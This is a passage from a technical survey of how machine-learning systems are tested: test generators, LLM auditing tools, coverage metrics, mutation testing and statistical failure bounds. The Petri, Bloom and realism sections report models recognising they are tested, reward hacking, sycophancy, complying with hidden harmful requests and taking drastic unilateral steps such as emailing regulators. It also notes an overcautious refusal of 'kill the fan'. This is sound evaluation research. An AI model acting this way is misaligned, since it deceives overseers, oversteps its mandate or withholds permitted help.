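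Conventional test generators, such as fuzzers and symbolic execution tools, do much worse on learned systems, although fuzzing still suits the libraries underneath. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^1888 forms, and almost all of them look like static. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that only a tiny part of the input space is meaningful for a given task. Crashes are also little help. A square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number, but an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. Symbolic execution has few conditions to solve, because every input runs the same code. Treating each neuron as a branch that is either on or off would add conditions, but a network of 1,000 neurons would then have up to 2^1000 paths, which is too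 many to explore.

Generators for learned systems therefore usually start from something realistic and change it in a direction that makes a failure more likely.

### Following the gradient

A neural network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs, which gives testers one advantage. A tester who has the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect each output. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore, a tool that Pei and colleagues built, uses them to adjust the input instead.

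DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled seed input that several models all put in the same class, c. It picks one model j at random, along with a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and changes the input x to increase

Σ_{i≠j} F_i(x)[c] − λ1 F_j(x)[c] + λ2 f_n(x).

F_i(x)[c] is the probability that model i assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms favour inputs for which model j gives class c a low probability and the other models give it a high one. The last term favours inputs that activate neurons earlier tests did not. The constants λ1 and λ2 set the relative weights of the terms. DeepXplore repeatedly changes the input by a small step along the gradient until the models disagree, then saves the input as a test.

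For example, the two models can be the two-weight classifier before and after the repair. Their scores are 2x1 − x2 and 2x1 − 0.5x2, and both output "positive" for the seed (1, 1). A simplified objective is the second score minus the first, which is 0.5x2. Its gradient is (0, 0.5), so each step of size 1 adds 0.5 to x2. After two steps the input is (1, 2), the scores are 0 and 1, and the models disagree.

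Pei and colleagues included the neuron term because searching for disagreement alone might keep finding versions of the same mistake. They restricted the changes to keep the inputs plausible. For photographs, DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one small rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it could add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's permissions and components) but not remove any, so the app would still work. On average, DeepXplore found one disagreement per second on a laptop.

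The method needs the weights, at least two models for the task, and someone to write the restrictions. Many later generators need neither the weights nor a second model.

### Searching without gradients

A genetic algorithm can search for failures using only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of inputs, scores them, discards the worst, and replaces those by combining and randomly altering the rest. Random changes to pixels mostly add noise, so the choice of what to alter matters a lot.

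Many generators alter a latent vector, a short list of numbers that a generative model turns into an image. A small change to the vector can change the slant of a digit or the colour of a car, and the result usually still looks like a digit or a car. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with three kinds of generative model. Each search started from a vector whose image the classifier labelled correctly, and tried to minimise

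fitness(x) = (probability of the expected class) − (highest probability of any other class).

If a classifier gives a handwritten 5 a probability of 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 3, the fitness is the difference, 0.5. The search stops when the fitness is negative, which means that the classifier now gives another class a higher probability. Until then, the algorithm keeps the vectors with the lowest fitness, joins the first part of one to the last part of another, and adds random noise. It doubles the noise whenever the best fitness has not changed since the last round. It also keeps every number within the range used in the generative model's training, since vectors outside that range tend to produce nonsense.

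Tests of automated driving can use the same kind of search. Each scenario is represented by a list of numbers describing, for example, the bends in the road, the time of day and the speed of a pedestrian who steps out. A simulator runs the scenario, and the fitness might be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. This tests the whole car, not just its vision model.

Simulated driving has two drawbacks. A rendered street lacks some of the glare, noise and clutter of a real one, so a vision model may fail only because the picture looks artificial, or pass only because it is too clean. Failures found in simulation therefore need confirming with recorded data or on a test track. The same scenario may also end differently each time, for example if small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software change when the brakes act. If a scenario causes a collision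 in 20 percent of runs, one run will miss it 80 percent of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 11 percent of the time. Searching makes single runs even less reliable as evidence, because it keeps the lowest scores and so favours unlucky runs as well as dangerous scenarios. It is safer to rerun the lowest-scoring scenarios several times and report a collision rate for each.

### Searching over the features of a request

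To find text inputs on which a model fails, a tester can describe requests by named features and search over those features. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents STELLAR-D, a tool that does this. It extends *STELLAR* (2026), which was designed only to find as many failures as possible and tended to find the same few kinds.

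Sorokin and colleagues define a test problem as an application, a search domain D, a fitness function F and an oracle O. Each point in D is a combination of content features (a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4), style features (polite, slangy) and perturbations (missing words, filler words, words that sound alike). For the assistants in cars, F has three parts:

- f1, how good the wording of the reply is, as scored by a judge model
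- f2, how well the venue or the car's new settings match the request
- f3, the distance between the request and the nearest one in an archive of earlier failures.

The search minimises f1 and f2 and maximises f3. The oracle reports a failure if f1 or f2 is below 0.75. For safety tests, a single safety score replaces f1 and f2.

STELLAR-D begins with 20 random combinations of features. A language model turns each into a request, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4", and the application answers it. The algorithm then selects promising tests, swaps and alters their features, and runs the new requests. Each round, it also replaces some of the weakest tests with fresh ones and archives any failure that is far enough from those already there. STELLAR-D chooses the fresh tests at random, while a variant called STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and keeps the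 one farthest from the archive.

The experiments covered five systems, tested with different language models for a total of 18 configurations. SafeQA sends malicious questions to a standalone language model. NaviQA-I and NaviQA-II recommend places to drivers, and CarQA-I and CarQA-II control windows, lights and heating. NaviQA-II and CarQA-II belong to BMW. Each method was run six times per configuration, with two hours per run. The baselines were random sampling and combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of four features at a time. The table gives the mean number of failures per run, averaged over the language models. The percentage is coverage, the share of all known clusters of similar failures that a method reached.

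| System | Random | Combinatorial | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 77 (65%) | 83 (61%) | 207 (50%) | 115 (60%) | 120 (58%) |
| NaviQA-I | 50 (82%) | 48 (85%) | 136 (75%) | 89 (84%) | 91 (86%) |
| NaviQA-II | 125 (94%) | 122 (94%) | 196 (94%) | 143 (98%) | 147 (99%) |
| CarQA-I | 25 (54%) | 57 (28%) | 90 (47%) | 56 (47%) | 50 (50%) |

STELLAR found between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many failures as random sampling. STELLAR-DS found between 1.2 and 2 times as many, and its failures were more varied than STELLAR's on every system. On CarQA-II the guided searches did little better than random sampling, with STELLAR-DS finding 147 failures per run against 144. Combinatorial testing also found more failures than both diversified versions on CarQA-I with two of the three language models, but they were much less varied.

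Sorokin and colleagues conclude that diversified search (STELLAR-DS) detects failures at a rate comparable to STELLAR's. That seems too generous, since STELLAR-DS found 25 to 45 percent fewer failures on the four systems in the table. The coverage figures, however, probably understate the benefit of guided search. They are based on equal-sized samples of failures from each method, limited by whichever method found the fewest. Random sampling matches STELLAR-DS on that measure, at 78 percent overall. But a tester would keep all the failures, and a method that finds more of them has more chances to reach a rare cluster.

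The counts also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for car control but only 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. A search that minimises a judge's score will find inputs on which the judge is wrong as well as inputs on which the application fails. However, a BMW specialist reviewed clusters of failures from CarQA-II and considered all the types realistic. In the most common type, the assistant carried out only part of a request. In a rarer one, it refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because the word "kill" set off a safety filter.

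### Language models that act as testers

STELLAR-D tests one request at a time. Some failures of language models appear only in long conversations or when the model uses tools, and a fixed list of features describes these situations poorly. Another approach is to have a second language model improvise the test.

Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a situation to try. An auditor model turns it into a scenario, writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target model and makes up the tools' results. It can also roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, and people read the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic first tested Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the target found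 evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional employer and tried to report it to outsiders. A few models did so even when the employer was only dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were following a familiar story pattern more than weighing the harm.

Petri is meant for discovering problems. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring how common a known problem is. Models analyse a description of the behaviour, write many scenarios that might bring it out, and play them out with the target. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the tool reports the share that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models that they had instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instruction. The tenth was told to promote itself, which the ordinary model did about as often.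 The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, though the prompts had been refined using that judge's mistakes.

Repeated runs differ here, as they do in driving simulators. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, results were steady for scenarios with very high or very low average scores but varied widely for those in the middle, so a single transcript from a middle-scoring scenario is weak evidence about the model.

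#### When the target can tell that it is a test

A scenario is less useful if the target model can tell that it is artificial, because the model may behave better in a test than in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and revised the seed instructions. Together these changes produced a median reduction of 47 percent in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But the temptations in the scenarios became less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour after such a change could therefore mean that the test had become weaker.

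Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured realism more strictly in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They gave a copy of the target model one Petri transcript and one from real use, and asked which looked more real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the Petri transcript 10 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2 percent of the time, whereas a model that could not tell them apart would choose it half the time. What a model mentions unprompted gives a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and this comparison is probably closer to an upper bound.

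They tried two improvements. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each action, a copy of the target criticises them, and the most realistic one is used after two rounds of revision. This raised the figures to 26 and 7 percent. DISH runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code, with the usual system prompt and tools. On coding tasks, it raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 percent, but no other model got above 3 percent. Using both methods worked better than using either alone. Anthropic has included a version of DISH as an add-on to Petri 3.0, and has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose single prompts were hard to tell from real ones, but giving it to the auditor did not make whole conversations more realistic.

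More realistic scenarios also brought out different failures. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, but stopped when the scenario included a colleague it could contact. Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. With the same computing power, longer audits with more attempts found more bad behaviour than critique refinement did, but in less believable conversations. This makes them reasonable for listing possible failures but poor for predicting behaviour in use.

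The auditor is also a source of variation. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material and measured reward hacking, defined here as a coding agent using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 for one pairing of auditor and target. Giving it transcripts of the target's past behaviour raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1 for another pairing, and most of that rise also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of a paper about the behaviour. The extra material had no consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or harmful compliance. Petri scores for reward hacking are therefore comparable only if the auditor and its materials were the same.

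### Invalid inputs and changed labels

The main objection to generated tests is that many of the failures they report are not real failures. An altered image may no longer show anything, or it may show something else. Suppose a search starts from an image of a 5 and changes it until the classifier outputs 3. If the image now looks like a 3, the classifier is right, but the generator still counts an error because the expected label is still 5. This is hard to avoid, since one of the easiest ways to change a good classifier's output is to turn the image into a different digit.

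Riccio and Tonella tested how often this happens. They call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it a label from the task. A valid image need not be realistic, since a strangely coloured dog is still recognisable as a dog. They ran five generators, all from 2022 or earlier, and showed the resulting images to 220 people, with two people assessing each image. In the table, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their original label.

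| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches of pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixel noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% |

The house-number images that Sinvad generated looked valid, but nearly all of them no longer showed the number they started with. People confirmed only about six of its 100 reported failures. These figures are rough, because every digit started as a 5 and the two assessors often disagreed about house numbers. Results were better for larger photographs, where 83 to 100 percent of valid images kept their label, but each generator produced only 20 photographs, all starting from images of pizza.

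Newer generative models have helped. Maryam and colleagues, with 364 human assessors, found that older and simpler models are good enough for digits. On more complex photographs, diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced up to 80 percent more valid inputs with the right label. Generators can also stay closer to typical images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

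w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. On handwritten digits, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of tests that people accepted from 11 to 20 out of 25, but made the accepted images about a fifth less varied on a measure of visual difference. DLFuzz has a similar tradeoff, because its tiny changes rarely spoil an image but can't take it far from the seed.

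Bad inputs can also be filtered out afterwards. The automatic filters that Riccio and Tonella tried matched human judgements 78 percent of the time. They rejected many readable digits only because the background was not fully black, and accepted photographs that people found meaningless. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports 97 percent average accuracy for a method that combines several measures of image difference and has a person label some of the images. A cut-off on one quality score is less reliable. *TestifAI* (2026) shows that one image can be recognisable and another unrecognisable even when both have the same score on a common measure.

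Sorokin and colleagues had two specialists review 50 generated text requests for navigation, and the specialists judged 93.5 percent valid on average. Invalid requests may still be more common among the reported failures than among requests in general. One failing test told the car to "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left." The assistant was supposed to turn the lights on but left them off. The request doesn't include "on" or "off", so it is debatable whether the assistant failed.

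Invalid inputs matter less when the concern is an attack. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because an attacker can make changes that no camera would produce. For ordinary use, a person should look at a sample of the reported failures before anyone cites the number of failures or uses them to repair the model.

### Choosing which inputs to label first

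A team with a deployed system may not need to generate test inputs, because its users supply thousands of real ones every day. These are valid by definition, but they have no labels, and the team can label only a few. Test prioritisation ranks them so that the likely failures come first.

Conventional testers can order tests by how much new code each one covers. *DeepGini* (2019) reports that the equivalent for neural networks, ordering by the neurons each input activates, works badly, and proposes a score based only on the classifier's output probabilities:

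DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_k²,

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Suppose a model gives one scan probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for three diagnoses. The score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185. For a second scan the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) = 0.655. The team should label the second scan first. The score is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all the classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives 0.667.

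A later replication, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), supports using simple scores such as DeepGini over more elaborate methods. The simple scores perform much alike because they rank inputs similarly. With two classes, DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. DeepGini, entropy and the probability of the less likely class all depend only on how close p is to one half, and all rise as it gets closer, so they rank inputs identically. With more classes the rankings can differ, but usually not by much.

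DeepGini takes little computation, but it works only for classifiers. The inputs it ranks highest may also be near-copies of each other, so a team that labels only those can end up with many examples of one failure. And because the method selects inputs the model is likely to get wrong, the error rate on those inputs doesn't directly measure the model's accuracy in use. The model could be wrong on 60 of the top 100 scans and still be right on 99 percent of all scans.

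## Judging when testing is enough

No team can test every input, so it has to decide when to stop. Developers of conventional software often use coverage to decide. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches that they take. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a standard for European space software that requires 100 percent statement coverage at two critical levels. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, as the fare function showed, but low coverage is a useful warning that the tests have skipped much of the code.

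Statement coverage can't show that a neural network needs more testing, because almost any single input runs all of the code. Branch coverage has the same weakness, since hardly any branch in the code depends on what the input contains. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which describes an early fuzzer for neural networks, makes the same point about conventional coverage measures in general.

Researchers have tried measuring how much of the network the tests exercise, planting faults to see whether the tests detect them, and treating the tests as a statistical sample. Only the statistical approach estimates how often the system will fail in use.

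### Coverage inside the network

Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for each input. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, φ(x, n) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The idea is that a neuron no test has activated may contribute to untested behaviour, just as a line of code no test has run may.

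Ma and colleagues considered a single threshold too coarse. Their tool, DeepGauge, first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. It then divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

This is k-multisection neuron coverage. Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the range instead:

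NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × |N|).

Ma and colleagues treat activations inside the range as the network's main function and those outside it as corner cases, and they expect failures in both.

For example, suppose a network has four neurons, each with a range of 0 to 1 in training, and a tester runs two inputs.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
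|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Input B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the inputs activate neurons 1 and 4, so neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50 percent. Setting k = 2 divides each neuron's range into a lower and an upper half. The inputs reach both halves for neuron 1 and one half for each of the others, so k-multisection coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. Only neuron 4's output goes above its range, and no neuron's output goes below its range, so boundary coverage is 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

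Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, compares the whole pattern of activations with the patterns from training. One version of it is

DSA(x) = d(x, a) / d(a, b),

where d is the distance between two patterns. Among the training examples of the class that the model assigns to x, a is the one nearest to x. Among the training examples of all other classes, b is the one nearest to a. Suppose the model labels input A "cat", the nearest cat from training has the pattern (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.3), and the nearest dog to that cat has the pattern (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.3). The distances are 0.3 and 0.5, so the surprise is 0.6. To turn surprise into a coverage measure, the tester divides its range into buckets and counts the buckets that the tests reach. If input B has a surprise of 1.7 and there are four equal buckets from 0 to 2, the two inputs reach two buckets, or 50 percent.

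### Why neuron coverage lost its standing

Neuron coverage at least doesn't reach 100 percent after one input. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and reached 58, 76 and 84 percent coverage on three networks. But the figure depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured eight networks and found average coverage of 86 percent at a threshold of 0, 23 percent at 0.2 and 1 percent at 0.75. The same tests could therefore meet an 80 percent target at one threshold and fall far short at another, and nobody knows how to choose the threshold.

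Most of the early evidence for coverage came from adversarial examples, inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. On one digit classifier, Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary test images. With each neuron's range divided into 10,000 sections, the share of sections reached rose from 39.7 to 52.3 percent, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1 to 16.2 percent. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting defects. However, the number of tests had also doubled, which can raise coverage by itself. If activations fell evenly and at random over a neuron's range, 10,000 tests would reach about 63 percent of the sections and 20,000 would reach about 86 percent, whether or not any of the new tests exposed a failure.

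Doubts about the coverage criteria appeared quickly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples are found throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural examples are sparse. It attributes the failures found in high-coverage testing more to the adversarial search than to the coverage. Another 2019 paper states its main finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

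Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the broadest early test. They used networks for recognizing digits, classifying small photographs and steering a car, and started each set of tests from 100 images. They altered the images with two standard attack algorithms, to which they added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the weight of this term, the strength of the attack and the layers it targeted, they produced 2,095 sets of tests with different coverage. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three properties that a good set of tests might have. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

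| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the model gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of outputs over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues traced the uneven outputs to handwritten 8s, which tend to activate more neurons than other digits. The easiest way to increase coverage was therefore to make every digit look more like an 8. When the team altered a balanced set of digits to raise coverage by about 40 percent, the model labelled 45 percent of the results "8".

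The attacks' average success at producing wrong outputs fell from 65 percent without the extra term to 35 percent at its highest weight. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because an algorithm that pursues two goals will usually do worse at the first. But they also found almost no strong positive correlations in tests from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving models, so the problem was not limited to their own algorithm. Many of the driving images had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles.

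Coverage is also a worse guide for generating tests than simpler alternatives. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with gradient-based methods and concluded that the coverage-guided methods were less effective. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed this conclusion.

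#### What defenders reply

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that researchers have judged coverage by the wrong standard. A test set that contains only strange inputs may expose many failures and still leave ordinary behaviour untested, so its coverage should be low. Conventional coverage has a similar problem. Harel-Canada and colleagues themselves cite research that found little correlation between code coverage and defect detection. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't call it useless.

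This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give a tester a reason to stop at any particular coverage figure. Coverage may be more useful for inspecting how a set of tests exercises a network. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that produces coverage reports for this purpose.

Other defenders have proposed better criteria. NLC, from 2023, has no threshold and measures how much the activations in each layer vary, separately and together, over a set of tests. Kim and colleagues show why it can't serve as a stopping rule. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls. To prevent this, NLC ignores any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the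 tests. It is 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 come first, because all four count, and 100 if they come last, because those two are ignored.

Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the NLC score varied by up to 10.4 percent. Each model's last layer contributed over 89 percent of its total score. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell what share of the testing is done. They conclude that a coverage criterion should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known upper limit. Kim and Yoo, who helped write the critique, had designed surprise adequacy, a rival to NLC, but readers can check the critique's calculations themselves.

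#### Coverage in language models

Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added either 5,000 altered texts that made it fail or 5,000 similarly altered texts that did not. Both test sets were the same size, so the comparison is much more informative than the one in DeepGauge.

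Alterations that made the models fail raised coverage barely more than harmless ones did. In models such as Llama 2, which generate text one word at a time, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Averaged over all criteria and models, the difference was about 0.3 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be much use to a tester. With a threshold of 0.25, the ordinary texts alone activated every neuron in BERT, so a tester who aimed for full coverage would have stopped before looking at any unusual texts.

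Ren and colleagues had better results when they used coverage to measure variety. Coverage rose as expected with more widely spread texts in 26 of 33 configurations, and with a more even mix of classes in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 3.35 or 4.56 percent more failing inputs (they report both figures). The largest model had 7 billion parameters and none was newer than 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. Users without access to a model's weights cannot measure these criteria.

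### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults that the tester has planted. In the fare function, a tester might change `age < 5` to `age <= 5`. Testers call the altered program a mutant, and a test "kills" the mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. Tests at ages 3, 30 and 70 don't kill this mutant even though they run every line, but a test at age 5 does. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

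DeepCrime, which Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella presented in 2021, does this for neural networks. It plants a fault in the training data or the training program, trains a new model and runs the tests on that model. The faults imitate mistakes developers have made in real projects, such as wrong labels, missing training data, an unsuitable loss function or a badly chosen learning rate.

A single training run cannot settle whether the tests detected the fault, because two runs of the original program also produce different models. Suppose the original program gives an average accuracy of 90 percent and the mutant gives 89.5 percent, and in both cases the accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the tester trains each program once, the mutant will do at least as well as the original about 24 percent of the time. If the tester trains each 20 times, the standard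 error of the difference between the averages is

0.5 × √(2/20) = 0.16 points,

so a difference of 0.5 points is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. DeepCrime therefore compares repeated trainings, and counts a mutant as killed only if the difference is statistically significant and large enough compared with the variation between runs.

Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 faulty versions, called mutants, of a classifier of small photographs. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them. A set of slightly altered images, for which the original model's outputs stayed the same, detected 46. The difference is too small to rank the test sets, but it shows that inputs that expose no failure in the current model can help detect a fault in another version. The 57 mutants that the ordinary set missed don't necessarily all indicate weak tests, because some planted faults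 may do no noticeable harm.

Detecting DeepCrime's faults is a more meaningful goal for testers than activating neurons, because the faults resemble ones that developers make. However, training each of 101 mutants 20 times takes 2,020 runs, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. DeepMutation, an earlier tool, can avoid retraining by altering the weights of a finished model, such as by adding random noise, but few developers make mistakes of that kind. A high mutation score also does not show how often the correctly trained model fails. Kim and colleagues recommend planted faults mainly for comparing coverage criteria, because nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults.

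### What a run without failures proves

If the tests are a random sample of the inputs that the system will meet in use, a tester can calculate how often the system could still be failing. Suppose it fails on a share p of inputs. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a run without failures would have only a 5 percent chance:

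(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to a system with 10 million uses a day.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
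| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

So a team that has run 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.16 percent.

A good system can also miss the target by bad luck. If the true failure rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, there is only a 22 percent chance that 3,000 tests will all pass. A fairer plan allows some failures and uses more tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for the number needed:

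n ≥ (z_{1−α} √(p(1 − p)) + z_{1−β} √(p0(1 − p0)))² / (p − p0)².

Here p0 is the highest acceptable failure rate, p is the rate the team expects, α is the risk of rejecting a system that fails at rate p, and β is the risk of accepting one that fails at rate p0. Each z is the matching value from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a risk of 5 percent. With p0 at 0.1 percent, p at 0.05 percent and both risks at 5 percent, the team needs about 31,500 tests and can accept the system with up to about 22 failures. The rule of three requires only about a tenth as many tests.

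#### How the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a team writes 100 requests and has a language model paraphrase each one 29 times, giving 3,000 tests. If the paraphrases of a request always pass or fail together, the team effectively has 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The correct bound will usually lie between those figures.

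It also assumes that the tests come from the operational distribution. Tests from a search for failures do not, because the search favours difficult inputs. Tests that developers make up do not either, because they probably leave out many things that users do. Even a random sample of last year's requests becomes less representative as users find new purposes for the system.

If a team changes the model's weights, the system prompt or the code around the model, the earlier tests no longer bound the new system's failure rate. Testing again after every change gives the team more chances to pass by luck. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a team retrains it 20 times without improving it and draws new tests each time, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version will pass. Reporting only the successful attempt makes the evidence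 look much stronger than it is.

Errors in the oracle also weaken the bound, because an undetected failure counts as a pass. Some language models can detect that they are being tested, as Ahlqvist and colleagues found with Claude models, so their behaviour in tests may not represent their behaviour in use.

#### Error bars on a benchmark score

A benchmark score is also an estimate from a sample. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

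s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

OpenAI tested compliance with its Model Spec on 596 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89 percent of them, with a margin of error of ±2.5 points, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. The margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about ±3.7 points if the samples are independent. These figures alone don't show that either model complies more often, although a prompt-by-prompt comparison might.

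The 596 prompts cover only 225 clauses, so they are not fully independent. If results for prompts on the same clause have a correlation of 0.5, the interval around 89 percent widens to about ±3.4 points. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were in the set, not for mistakes by the judge or differences between the prompts and real conversations.

The formula is also unreliable when failures are rare. If a model passes all of its tests, s = 1 and the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. The rule of three is appropriate in that case.

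### Matching the tests to the conditions of use

Wiesbrock illustrates the effect of an unrepresentative sample with a model that classifies 95 percent of cat pictures and 85 percent of dog pictures correctly. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Both check the outputs correctly. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on pictures of randomly chosen German cats and dogs would be about 90.7 percent.

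Both testers can correct their results by weighting the accuracy for each animal by how common the animal is. But the first tester's corrected estimate is less precise than one from a random sample, because only 100 dogs represent 43 percent of the population. Its confidence interval is about ±3.1 points, compared with ±1.8 for 1,000 pictures drawn at random.

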